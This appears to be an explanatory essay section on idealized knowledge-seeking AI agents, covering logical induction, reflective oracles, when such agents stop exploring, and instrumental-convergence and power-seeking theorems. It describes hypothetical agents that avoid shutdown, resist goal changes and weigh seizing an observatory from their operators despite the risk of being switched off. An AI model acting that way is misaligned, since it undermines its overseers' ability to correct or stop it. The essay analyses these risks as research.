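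### Truths that the axioms leave open

The same problem arises in mathematics, without any mysterious boxes. Kurt Gödel proved that if the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent, they can't prove their own consistency. Suppose a program searches for a contradiction in these axioms and stops if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program runs forever, but nobody can prove this from the axioms. An agent can still learn in the limit that the program runs forever, just as it can learn whether any other program stops. So the designer doesn't need to exclude a truth from the goal just because the agent can't prove it.

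The continuum hypothesis is a harder case. It states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. The standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it, and adding it to them doesn't yield any new theorems about which programs stop. Some mathematicians think it has no truth value at all. If the designer includes it among the questions that count, the agent won't be able to determine how to answer it by observation or calculation.

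The agent could at least assign a probability to a truth it can't compute. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI described logical induction, a method by which a computer can assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved or refuted. The method treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. Simple programs trade these tickets, and the method sets the prices so that no program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the method kept pricing "this digit of pi is a 7" at 0.5 for a long series of digits it hadn't had time to calculate. If about one in ten of those digits is a 7, a program could profit steadily by selling the tickets, so the price has to fall toward 0.1.

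Prices approach 1 for every provable statement and 0 for every refutable one. If the axioms neither prove nor refute a statement, its price converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1. The limiting prices are consistent with one another, so those of the continuum hypothesis and its negation add up to 1. But the limits for undecided statements depend on choices left to the designer, such as how much money each trading program starts with. One version might end up at 0.3 for the continuum hypothesis and another at 0.7, and both would meet the method's standard.

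Logical induction similarly comes to assign a high probability that the search for a contradiction will find nothing within a million steps, or within any other fixed number, but its probability that the search will run forever never approaches 1. A learner that assumed from the start that the search would run forever would be right if the axioms are consistent.

Rewarding an agent for certainty about open statements would give it a reason to adopt new axioms. It could add the continuum hypothesis or its negation as an axiom and immediately be certain. Fixing the axioms and counting only what follows from them would prevent this, but the agent would then get no credit for truths it could learn in the limit, such as the axioms' consistency.

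### An agent inside the world it models

All the agents discussed so far stand outside their worlds, sending in actions and receiving observations. A real machine is part of its world, which may also contain other machines that try to predict what it will do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose hypotheses describe entire universes, including the agents themselves. Such an agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

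The ordinary universal prior doesn't allow for this. It covers universes that a computer can approximate from below, but no computer can do this for an agent that uses the prior to make decisions. The agent's hypotheses therefore don't include a universe that contains the agent, and the proofs that the agent's predictions will become accurate no longer apply.

The designer can't just add the missing universes, because one of them might contain a machine that works out what the agent predicts and does the opposite. Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein developed a solution called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about how likely a machine is to print 1, even if that machine uses the oracle. Suppose a machine asks the oracle whether its own probability of printing 1 is above one half, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always gives the same answer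 would be wrong. But if it answers yes or no at random with equal probability, the machine prints 1 exactly half the time. The definition allows random answers in borderline cases like this, so there is no contradiction.

Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles, and a new kind of oracle they introduce, to construct priors that do include universes containing such agents. Reflective oracles let agents have different priors and plan indefinitely far ahead. But when a program never produces an answer, a reflective oracle may assign it an arbitrary one. The new oracle ignores such programs, but all agents that use it must have the same prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

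With either oracle, an agent's predictions converge to the truth if its universe is one of its hypotheses. The paper also shows that, with reflective oracles, the agent's total prediction loss is at most the length of the shortest program for its universe. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the agent loses at most 1,000 bits, however long it runs.

An agent that models itself need not be harder to approximate. Leike constructed a reflective oracle that is limit computable, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) constructs a class of limit-computable strategies for players who consider one another's strategies possible. Even if the players don't know the game in advance, some of these strategies come close to an equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain much by changing strategy alone.

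Meulemans and colleagues study agents that seek reward. A dogmatic prior can stop these agents from exploring, as it can with AIXI. Modeling themselves can make this worse, because they may treat any departure from their usual behavior as evidence that they live in a universe with little reward. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any world and any deterministic policy, there are beliefs that make the policy seem optimal and that the agent's observations never contradict.

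This kind of information-seeking agent would have more reason to try something new, but it could also gain information from its own arbitrary choices. Suppose it considers two universes equally likely, one in which it pulls the left lever next and one in which it pulls the right. Whichever it pulls, it learns which universe it is in and gains 1 bit of information, even if neither lever is connected to anything. The designer could prevent this by counting only what the agent learns from its observations. The agent would then get credit for learning about itself only when it observed something new, such as by inspecting its own circuits.

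## Would such an agent ever stop inquiring?

An agent can find the right answer early and go on testing it forever. A learner that settles a question in the limit eventually stops changing its answer, but it cannot tell which change was the last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes William James's remark that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer. Whether this uncertainty keeps an agent inquiring depends on the resources another observation would take and on the agent's other goals.

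### Announcing an answer

In a stricter task, finite identification, the learner may observe for as long as it needs but must then give one correct, final answer.

If emeralds might switch from green to blue at some unknown point, a learner can still settle on the right answer by guessing "all green" until it sees a blue one. But if it announces "all green" as its final answer after 1,000 green emeralds, it will be wrong if emerald 1,001 is blue, because the first thousand look the same either way. It can make the same mistake however many emeralds it waits to see. If it never announces a final answer, it fails when all emeralds are green.

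A blue emerald would settle the question at once. In general, a learner can finitely identify the right one of several rival hypotheses only if each is verifiable with certainty. The designer can sometimes make them verifiable by adding an assumption. For example, if any switch must come within the first 1,000 emeralds, the learner can announce its answer after the thousandth. A limit on changes of mind can also help. A learner judging whether exactly two 1s will appear can stop once it sees a third, but must keep watching if it has seen only two.

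### One more flip

When observations involve chance, even a choice between two hypotheses may never become certain. Suppose a coin lands heads either 50% or 60% of the time, and the agent starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of one half. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the 60% hypothesis by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If the coin is fair, heads and tails are about equally common, so the odds typically shrink with each flip by a factor of

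$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1.2\times 0.8}}\approx e^{0.0204},$$

or about 2%. After 1,000 flips, 500 of them heads, the odds are 1.4 in a billion. An ordinary run of luck could make them several hundred times larger or smaller, but they can't reach zero, because a biased coin could produce any sequence that a fair one could.

The agent therefore expects the next flip to provide about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ bits. It will prefer another flip to doing nothing if flips carry no penalty, later information counts as much as earlier information, and it has nothing else to learn. The same will be true after a million flips.

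An agent that earns a point for guessing the bias correctly also keeps flipping. After those 1,000 flips, no single flip could change its guess, so one more flip on its own is worth nothing to it. But a batch of 112 flips is worth something, because 112 heads in a row would change its guess.

A real machine might stop inquiring by accident. If it stored the probability that the coin is fair as an ordinary 64-bit number, it would round that probability to exactly 1 after about 1,800 flips. It would then expect to learn nothing more, and no later evidence could lower that probability.

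Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a machine that checks its work endlessly, though it doesn't value knowledge for its own sake. An article from IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of technology, quotes the passage. The machine's task is to make at least a million paperclips, and it seems to have done so. But a sensible Bayesian agent would never assign exactly zero probability to having failed, so it makes more paperclips to reduce that probability. Bostrom also imagines it building a huge computer to clarify its thinking. The article's author isn't sure how seriously to take such remote possibilities.

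If a machine's task is to have made a million paperclips by midnight, it has no reason to keep counting them after the deadline, because nothing it discovers then can affect whether it succeeded. An information-seeking agent would still have a reason to count, because it values the discovery whether or not it can act on it.

### When waiting is always better

The agent with the free coin has a best policy: flip forever. Some other tasks that reward delay have no best policy. Suppose an agent can submit a report worth 1 − 2⁻ⁿ after *n* steps of study, and gets nothing if it never submits. Submitting one step later is always better, as with Wyeth and Hutter's one-time reward. If the agent only compares submitting now with submitting one step later, it will wait forever and score zero, the lowest possible score.

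Thomas Ferguson's textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications* defines stopping problems by a series of observations whose probabilities are known in advance and by the rewards for stopping at each point. The rewards include one for never stopping, which explains why the coin and the report differ.

| Task | Value of stopping after *n* steps | Value of never stopping | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
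| Learn about a coin, with free flips | Rises toward 1 bit | 1 bit | Never stop |
| Submit a report | 1 − 2⁻ⁿ | 0 | None |
| Guess a coin's bias, paying for each flip | Rises, then falls | Unlimited loss | Stop when the odds are long enough |

The lack of a best policy does little harm here, because an agent that commits to submitting at step 10 loses less than 0.001. But the agent must keep to that plan, because if at every step it made a new plan to submit ten steps later, it would never submit.

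A badly chosen score can also make an agent stop too soon. Ferguson describes a game in which a player watches tosses of a fair coin, may stop at any time, and receives the share of heads so far. If the first toss is heads, the player should stop, because 1 is the highest possible payoff. If it is tails, the player can wait until heads outnumber tails. Y. S. Chow and H. Robbins found a rule with an expected payoff of more than 0.79. An agent scored on the share of its predictions that were correct could use the same rule, and would seem to predict a fair coin correctly almost 80% of the time.

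### Is there always more to understand?

Such an agent might also keep inquiring forever because there may always be more to understand. *An Advent of Thought* (Kaarel, 2025) calls an endeavor "infinite" if, after any finite amount of progress, more remains to be done than has been done. Its main examples are mathematics, working out how to think, and inventing useful technologies. Flipping a coin forever wouldn't qualify. Kaarel discusses someone in a locked room who earns a reward each day for pressing the same button. This task never ends but involves hardly any novelty.

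The essay connects its three examples in a loop:

1. *From mathematics to thinking.* Mathematicians work with concepts and methods that somebody had to invent. If there is no end of mathematics to understand, there is no end of such tools to find, and so no end to working out how to think.
2. *From thinking to technology.* Ways of thinking are themselves a kind of technology, so technology is infinite if they are.
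3. *From technology back to mathematics.* Technology resembles mathematics and relies on it so heavily that one can hardly be infinite without the other.

If every step holds, the three are either all infinite or all finite, but the loop doesn't show which. To decide that, Kaarel relies on the impression that the theorems still to be proved matter more in total than those already proved, and concedes that the essay gives little justification for thinking this will always be so.

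Whether such an agent would ever stop inquiring can depend on how its task is described. In physics, for example, Kaarel thinks that identifying the fundamental laws is probably a finite problem, but that physics as a whole is probably infinite because physicists keep making new things to study, such as lasers and quantum computers. An agent told to understand the universe might therefore finish if "the universe" meant its laws, but not if it meant everything that anyone could build under them.

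Kaarel also admits that whether an endeavor is infinite depends on how one measures progress. Mathematics may seem finite to someone who only wants a proof of one theorem. A reader's comment on *An Advent of Thought* gives the example of an endless series of puzzles, each as novel as the last. If progress is measured by novelty, an infinite amount always remains. But if a game awards 1/2 point for the first puzzle, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third and so on, a player has 99.9% of all the available points after ten puzzles. If the game instead awards a single point for solving any one of the puzzles, the player has all the available points after the first.

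This dependence is a serious problem for the argument when applied to a maximizing agent. The simplest way to keep expected scores finite is to bound the score. But once an agent has more than half of the highest possible score, less remains than it already has, so by that measure the endeavor isn't infinite. A designer who chooses a bounded score whose maximum the agent can nearly reach therefore makes the task finite, however much mathematics there is. Kaarel suggests that the right measure might change as understanding grows, so that the important part always lies ahead. To build that into a utility function, the designer would have to specify in advance how future discoveries should change the measure.

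Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects in another comment that a finite, comprehensible learning algorithm could find all these concepts and ways of thinking, and that human brains already contain such an algorithm. He may be right, but he accepts that there may be infinitely many of them to find, so the algorithm could still have endless work to do.

How much there is to learn doesn't determine whether an agent stops inquiring. A coin offers only one bit, but an agent that can flip it without penalty never stops. An agent penalized for every book it opens might leave an infinite library after an afternoon.

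### Horizons and discounts

A designer can set a last step, after which nothing the agent learns counts toward its goal. If that is step 1,000, the agent has no reason to flip the coin at step 1,001. It won't stop any earlier, because every flip until then has some value and no downside. After the last step, all actions are equally good, so the agent may do anything, including flip the coin again. If the designer wants it to switch itself off, the goal has to include that.

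The last step must also be fixed. Leike and Hutter let an agent's lifetime depend on the current step, and an agent that always looks 1,000 steps ahead never reaches the end. A fixed horizon rules out every question that takes longer to answer. In return, according to *Superintelligence 12*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, short horizons and goals that take few resources to achieve should make long-term investments in infrastructure less worthwhile.

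Discounting does less than one might expect. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, the thousandth flip is still worth more than nothing, so an agent with free flips and no other interests continues forever. Discounting does give the report a best date. The agent now maximizes

$$0.99^n\,(1-2^{-n}),$$

which is highest at *n* = 6. It submits a report worth 0.984 before discounting. With a discount of 50% per step, it would submit after a single step, when the report is worth only 0.5.

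### Paying for answers

A penalty for each observation can make the agent stop. The theory of when to stop began with Abraham Wald's work on statistical testing in the 1940s. One of Ferguson's exercises concerns a manuscript with an unknown number of misprints. Each proofreading costs something, and so does each misprint that reaches the printer. Suppose that there are ten misprints on average, that each reading catches half of those left, that one misprint costs as much as one reading, and that the number caught is independent of the number left. The third reading should catch 1.25 misprints on average, so it saves more than it costs. The fourth should catch only about 0.63, so the proofreader stops after the third, even though the manuscript probably still contains a misprint.

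The same reasoning applies to the coin. If a correct guess earns 1 point and each flip subtracts a hundred-thousandth of a point, the agent should stop when the odds reach roughly 2,000 to 1, which typically takes about 375 flips. If the penalty per flip were a hundred times smaller, the agent should wait for odds of about 200,000 to 1, but that would take only about 600 flips.

The agent gives up some accuracy, since with the larger penalty per observation about one guess in 2,000 will be wrong. It also no longer maximizes understanding alone. Somebody has to decide how much electricity or time a bit of information is worth, and a penalty that is too high will keep the agent from starting on difficult questions. The agent also has a reason to reduce the electricity or time each observation takes, for example by acquiring its own equipment.

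### A list with a passing grade

A finite list of questions isn't enough to make an agent stop, because the agent keeps flipping the coin even when its list has only a single question about that coin. The designer also has to say when a question counts as answered. If an answer must reach a probability of 99.9%, the agent will typically get there after about 340 flips of a fair coin.

Bostrom doubts that such thresholds would reliably restrain a powerful machine, because it might reach 95% in a way no human would think of. His worry about endless checking is weaker here than in the paperclip case, because an idealized agent can calculate its own probabilities exactly from its history and so knows when it has passed the threshold. A real machine that was uncertain of its memory might still keep checking.

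The agent's incentives depend on when the designer applies the standard. Suppose the agent scores a point if its probability is above 99.9% at the end of its life. Once it passes that threshold, more flips can't raise its score but could bring its probability back down, so it has a reason to avoid evidence. The designer can remove this incentive by awarding the point permanently the first time the agent passes the threshold. Even then, the agent will ignore any important question that comes up during its research but isn't on the list. A list written by a physicist in 1890 would not have included questions about radioactivity, which Henri Becquerel discovered in 1896.

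### Exploring in bursts

Lattimore's BayesExp, the reward-seeking agent that sometimes switches to seeking information, needs neither a final date nor a list. At each step *t*, it calculates how much information it could expect to gain over its effective horizon, the number of steps that covers all but a small fraction εₜ of the discounted future. With a 1% discount per step and a fraction of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps.

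As Leike sets out the method, the agent then compares the expected gain with a threshold, which is also εₜ:

1. *If the gain is above the threshold*, the agent follows an information-seeking policy for a whole effective horizon.
2. *Otherwise*, it takes one step of its reward-seeking policy and makes the comparison again.

The threshold falls toward zero as the agent ages, because a fixed threshold would leave some questions unanswered forever. For example, an agent already 99.9% sure of hypothesis A can expect to gain at most 0.011 bits from testing the lever, so with a fixed threshold of 0.02 bits it might never run the test. With a falling threshold, it eventually does.

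But if the threshold falls too fast, the agent spends too much of its time exploring. Suppose its prior leaves it 10 bits to learn in total, and the threshold at step *t* is *t*^(−1/4) bits. The agent expects each burst of exploration to yield more than the current threshold, so the expected number of bursts so far can't exceed 10 divided by that threshold. By step one million, the threshold has fallen to 0.032 bits, which allows about 316 bursts of at most 344 steps each, or 11% of the agent's time. By step 100 million, it has fallen to 0.01 bits, which allows 1,000 bursts of at most 459 steps each, or less than 0.5% of the agent's time.

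Lattimore proved, as *AIXIjs* reports, that with a suitable schedule the agent's performance approaches the best possible on average. Leike and Hutter explain that this requires the effective horizon, the number of steps the agent must look ahead to cover a given fraction of its discounted future, to grow more slowly than the agent's age. Under a constant 1% discount, the horizon is the same at every age. If step *t* instead has a weight of 1/*t*², an agent of age *t* must look about 9*t* steps ahead to cover 90% of its discounted future. By the end of a single burst of exploration that long, it would have spent at least nine tenths of its life exploring.

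BayesExp's exploration becomes rarer but need not end. Suppose the agent has seen the coin land heads in 500 of 1,000 flips. Resolving its remaining doubt would provide about 4 × 10⁻⁸ bits of information, and the threshold in the example doesn't fall that low until after step 10²⁹. If the doubt remained by then, the agent would flip the coin again.

An agent using BayesExp doesn't have understanding as its only goal, since between bursts of exploration it ignores information that won't help it get reward. During bursts it has the opposite problem, because it may study things that don't affect its reward. Aslanides and colleagues also consider the schedule a drawback, because it is one more thing to choose.

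*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) uses chance in place of a threshold. Its agent, BoMAI, also seeks reward, but it acts in episodes. Before each episode, it calculates how much it expects to learn if it explores and multiplies this by a constant, η. The result, capped at 1, is the probability *p* that it explores for the whole episode. If it explores, a human mentor chooses its actions.

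*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) proves that the probability *p* of this exploration tends to zero. When *p* is below the cap, the agent expects to learn *p*/η from exploring. It explores with probability *p*, so exploration contributes *p*²/η to what it expects to learn in that episode. The total the agent can expect to learn is finite, so the sum of *p*² over all episodes must be finite, and *p* must therefore tend to zero.

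Even so, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent ever stops exploring. If *p* were 1/*i* in episode *i*, the squares of these probabilities would add up to only about 1.64, but the expected number of explorations would be about 14 in the first million episodes and would keep growing without limit. The designer also gives up any discovery that depends on an experiment the mentor would never try.

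## How much data, computing power and control would it seek?

An agent can keep inquiring forever with only two levers and a lamp, but it would usually learn more with better instruments, more computers and more control over its surroundings. Many writers on AI expect machines with almost any final goal to seek these things. How far this applies to an agent whose goal is knowledge depends on how the designer measures knowledge and on what the agent can already work out on its own.

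### Looking before leaping

Even agents that don't value knowledge for its own sake have a reason to seek it. Suppose the agent in the lever room wins 1 point for correctly naming hypothesis A or B, which it considers equally likely. It can expect 0.5 points if it guesses at once and 0.8 if it first gets a free pull of the left lever. A free pull of the right lever leaves its expected score at 0.5. Neither pull can lower that score, because the agent can ignore the result.

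The statistician I. J. Good published a general proof in 1967. Write *U*(*a* | *e*) for the expected utility of an act *a* after an observation *e*. Then

$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a U(a\mid e)\;\ge\;\max_a\sum_e P(e)\,U(a\mid e).$$

On the left, the agent looks first and picks the best act for each result, while on the right it must pick one act for all results. L. J. Savage proved the same result. Graves (2022), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends Good's argument to agents that are unsure exactly what they observed. The theorem assumes that looking itself doesn't lower the agent's utility and that the agent responds rationally to what it sees. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that it may still be false. In their view, looking first is rational only when it makes the agent's act depend on the answer to a question.

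An agent whose final goal is information has this reason too. Suppose one of two archives would teach it 10 bits and the other 2, but it does not know which is which and has time for only one. If it can read the labels first without using any of that time, it can expect to learn 10 bits from the archive it chooses instead of 6, although the labels themselves provide only 1 bit.

### The same means to different ends

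In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that machines with very different goals would all try to survive, keep their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom's similar list adds better technology. He reasons that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these things because they raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence.

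Two of the best-known examples involve machines that seek knowledge. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* quotes Bostrom's example of a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. Bostrom thinks that even this machine would often have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and eliminate potential threats. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined that a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved statement about prime numbers, might turn the whole planet into computers to help it.

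### Counting options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into theorems. Their agents act in worlds with finitely many states, always know which state they are in, and get a reward that depends only on that state. Suppose an agent can either shut itself down forever or enter a hall with two rooms and stay in one of them forever. The three possible endings carry rewards of 3, 1 and 0 per step, in some order. In four of the six possible orders, the 3 is in one of the rooms, so a patient agent enters the hall. With 99 rooms and a single best ending, the agent would enter the hall under 99% of the possible orders.

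The theorems generalize this counting to cases where two actions lead to parts of the world that the agent can't otherwise reach. If the options after the first action include a copy of those after the second, with the states relabeled, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favor the first as favor the second.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state *s* as its average ability to get reward from then on, over many possible reward functions *R*:

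$$\mathrm{Power}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\big].$$

Here γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, such as 0.99, and *V*\* is the discounted total reward under an optimal policy. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Shutdown then has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only get that state's reward. A free choice between two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards, and a free choice among nine has a power of 0.9.

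For agents that maximize average reward over an endless run, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid a state with no exit. In a world with the rules of the video game Pac-Man, for example, the player will usually avoid the ghosts, even though most of these reward functions don't resemble the game's score. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others. Their theorems apply only to optimal policies, although a later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to policies that machines learn.

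An agent that seeks information doesn't fit this model well, because its reward depends on its history and not just on where it is. It may learn a great deal on its first visit to a room and nothing on its tenth. A designer could treat every history as a separate state, but there would be little reason to count rearrangements of the rewards, because we already know what this agent is rewarded for. It expects to learn nothing once it is off, so it will avoid shutdown, as it would a known trap, for as long as it expects to learn anything by staying on. Curiosity has a similar effect in practice. Turner and colleagues note that in Atari games, avoiding the character's death helps an agent earn a curiosity reward as well as finish the game.

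### Having power and seeking it

Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first.

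Gallow then considers a machine whose desires we know nothing about. He assigns each possible outcome a random desirability, independently of the others. In any single choice between two acts, the machine is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one would bring it vast resources. He finds only three biases: toward acts that leave less to chance, toward keeping its current desires, and toward acts that allow more choices later. For example, if the machine can take one prize today or wait and choose from nine others, the chance that it likes today's best is only one in ten.

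The last of these biases differs from a bias toward survival. Suppose the machine can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Playing allows more choices later, so a machine with random desires will tend to play.

An agent built to seek information doesn't have random desires, and Gallow's bias toward acts that leave less to chance doesn't apply to it. The agent learns nothing from an act whose result it can predict, so it has a reason to favor acts with less predictable results. Gallow's point about the milk still applies. If the agent's list contains only one question, and a single pull will answer it, building a laboratory would only delay the answer.

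Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited form of convergence. He measures power by the range of probabilities that an agent can give to different outcomes. If a resource widens that range in every direction, any agent that cares which outcome occurs will prefer to have it, and will run at least a small risk to get it. Free information never narrows the range, a result closely related to Good's theorem. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that we can't always rank such choices by power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

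His proof relies on a choice like the following. An agent will get access to one of four archives, drawn at random. It can either rule one out, leaving the other three with a 1/3 chance each, or raise the chance of one to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. An agent that finds three archives equally informative and the fourth empty should rule out the empty one, because it is then certain to learn something, whereas the other option gives it a chance of only 5/6. An agent that finds three archives empty should raise the chance of the full one, because 1/2 is better than 1/3. Neither option therefore gives more power to both agents. Tarsney concludes that convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and may predict little about agents in a world with many powerful rivals.

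In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that these results fall far short of showing that machines would seek enough power to disempower humanity. He notes that he would find more money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and others' welfare. He also doubts that we can learn much by counting rearranged rewards. Most rearrangements of a kind person's values might favor robbing an old lady over helping her across the street, but that doesn't mean the person could easily have become a robber.

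Thorstad also proposes defeating the argument about shutdown by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among but never leave. By the same theorems, most reward functions then favor entering Dreamland. If agents would enter it, shutdown avoidance is easy to fix. If they wouldn't, because they would see that its states are much alike, then the original argument was wrong to predict their behavior by counting states.

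These objections are weaker against an agent that maximizes only knowledge. Unless its designer adds a concern for fairness, it has none to keep it from robbing the bank. It would also stay out of Dreamland, however many states Dreamland had, because counting sheep would teach it nothing. Sharadin objects in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that convergence arguments need an account of what it is to promote a goal. For an agent that maximizes expected information gain, the definition of its goal provides that account.

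It is less clear that the agent would try to keep its goal. If it came to want paperclips instead, it would probably learn less, which seems to give it a reason to resist the change. But Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals.

### Data or computing power

Bostrom's and Minsky's machines need computers because they can't yet work out everything that follows from what they know. An ideal Bayesian agent already knows every digit of pi and every theorem that follows from its axioms, so it gains no information by calculating them. It needs data, and therefore telescopes, microscopes and laboratories, but it would need a computer only to run an instrument. An agent with limited reasoning needs both data and computers, because its data may contain patterns that it hasn't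 had time to find.

The appetite for data, computing power and control also depends on what the designer measures.

| What the agent maximizes | Data | Computing power | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain, with unlimited reasoning | Anything that bears on its hypotheses | None | Enough to experiment and stay on |
| Information gain, with limited reasoning | Anything that bears on its hypotheses | Enough to interpret the data | Enough to experiment and stay on |
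| Surprise | A fair coin is enough | Little | Enough to keep the coin |
| Accuracy about its next observation | Little | Little | Enough to keep its surroundings quiet |
| Accuracy on a fixed list | Anything that bears on the list | Enough to work out the answers | Perhaps over the facts in question |
| Compression progress | Anything with undiscovered patterns | As much as possible | Enough to secure data and computers |

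A prior with finite entropy caps what the agent can learn, and so limits how much risk it will take to get resources. Suppose it can safely learn 10 more bits with the equipment it has. It could instead try to seize an observatory, but if it failed, its operators would switch it off for good and it would learn nothing. If success would bring its total to 12 bits, it will try only if the chance of failure is below one in six. If success would bring 1,000 bits, it will try even at a 98% chance of failure. A prior that leaves only 12 bits to learn rules out the 1,000-bit case.

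But an agent with little left to learn could still seek enormous resources. If learning the last hundredth of a bit takes a particle accelerator as long as the equator, the agent will want the accelerator, because it values only understanding and has no better use for the materials.

When the prior has infinite entropy, the demand for data can grow without end. Suppose the left lever gives green at some fixed rate, which the agent thinks could be any number between 0 and 1. Each extra bit of information halves the range of plausible rates. Because the error in an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of pulls, each extra bit requires four times as many pulls in total. A million pulls provide roughly 9 bits and a trillion roughly 19, so an agent that wanted to know the rate to ever more decimal places would soon want many levers to pull.

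### What one star could compute

Physics puts a limit on ordinary computing. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of memory at temperature *T* releases at least this much heat:

$$E=k_B T\ln 2,$$

where *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.4 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, that is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules per second, so a computer that captured all of it could erase roughly 10⁴⁷ bits per second. To get rid of the heat at that temperature, it would need a surface about as large as a sphere somewhat wider than the orbit of Mars. At 3 kelvin, it could erase a hundred times as many bits, but the surface would have to be at least a hundred million times larger.

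The Sun will shine for about another five billion years, enough to power around 2 × 10⁶⁴ bit erasures. If an agent searched for short descriptions of its data by trying every possible program, and each trial erased only one bit, it could try all programs of up to roughly 210 bits. The program that prints the digits of pi is about 1,000 bits, much too long to be found this way. A single one-gigawatt power station running for the same period would let the agent try all programs of up to roughly 150 bits. The rest of the Sun's output would add only about 60 bits, because each extra bit doubles the number of programs.

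These figures aren't an absolute ceiling, because a computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid Landauer's limit, and a sensible agent would search less crudely. But if a star's energy would give an agent even slightly more understanding than a power station's, the agent has a reason to seek it.

### Trying everything again

More control wouldn't necessarily keep a curious agent safe. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider reward-seeking agents whose performance is sure to approach the best possible in every computable world, judged from wherever the agent has ended up. They prove that for any event, such an agent will almost surely either cause it or eventually lose every recurring chance to do so. If the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome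 incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it could no longer destroy itself.

The proof assumes that the true world has no "heaven", meaning no way to get nearly the maximum reward forever. Suppose the room also contains a red button.

1. *Imagine that one more press leads to heaven.* The agent has pressed the button nine times and will never press it again. Some computable world fits everything it has seen so far, but rewards the tenth press with the maximum reward forever.
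2. *The agent can't ignore that world.* If it never presses the button again, it will do much worse than it could have done there, which breaks the guarantee. It therefore has to press again. The same argument applies after the tenth press and every later one.
3. *The risks add up.* If each press has a one in a thousand chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 5,000 presses is below 1%. Its chance of surviving endless presses is zero.

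A weaker guarantee, that performance becomes optimal on average over time, leads to nearly the same result, and BayesExp has this guarantee. AIXI does not, and it may stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another might start to give a reward of 1 forever at some unknown step. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets no reward, it expects less than 0.46 from trying it again, so it sticks with the first.

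This is consistent with the proof by Orseau and colleagues that their information-seeking agent avoids traps, because that agent avoids a trap only if it knows that it has nothing to learn there. An agent with a universal prior can rarely be completely certain of this. Suppose it is 99.9% sure that a door leads to an inescapable cell, and thinks it otherwise leads to an empty cupboard. Opening the door would provide about 0.011 bits. If later information counts 1% less per step, each step of delay reduces the value of opening the door by about 0.0001 bits. The agent will therefore stay away while it can still learn more than that per step in the room, and open the door once it can't. Without a discount, it might put off opening the door forever, like the agent whose report was always worth more a step later.

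Cohen and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this agent directly, because the proof relies on rewards from outside. They propose an agent that, like BoMAI, leaves exploration to a mentor, and they prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

### Do goals depend on intelligence?

This section has so far treated computers and survival only as means to knowledge. The British philosopher Nick Land denies that such means stay subordinate to another goal. He argues that a mind that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent will outcompete one that uses it for anything else. On this view, an intelligent agent will come to pursue greater intelligence for its own sake, whatever goal its designer gave it. Bostrom holds almost the opposite, that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal.

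Jessica Taylor, who helped develop reflective oracles, thinks an agent's goals depend only partly on its intelligence. She points out, against Land, that Bayes' rule and the maximization of expected utility leave the choice of utility function open, so a highly intelligent machine that wants only paperclips still seems possible. But she thinks some goals suit a given level of intelligence much better than others. An animal that can't do mathematics won't value an elegant proof, and an agent that learns more physics may find that nothing in its new theory corresponds exactly to what it used to care about.

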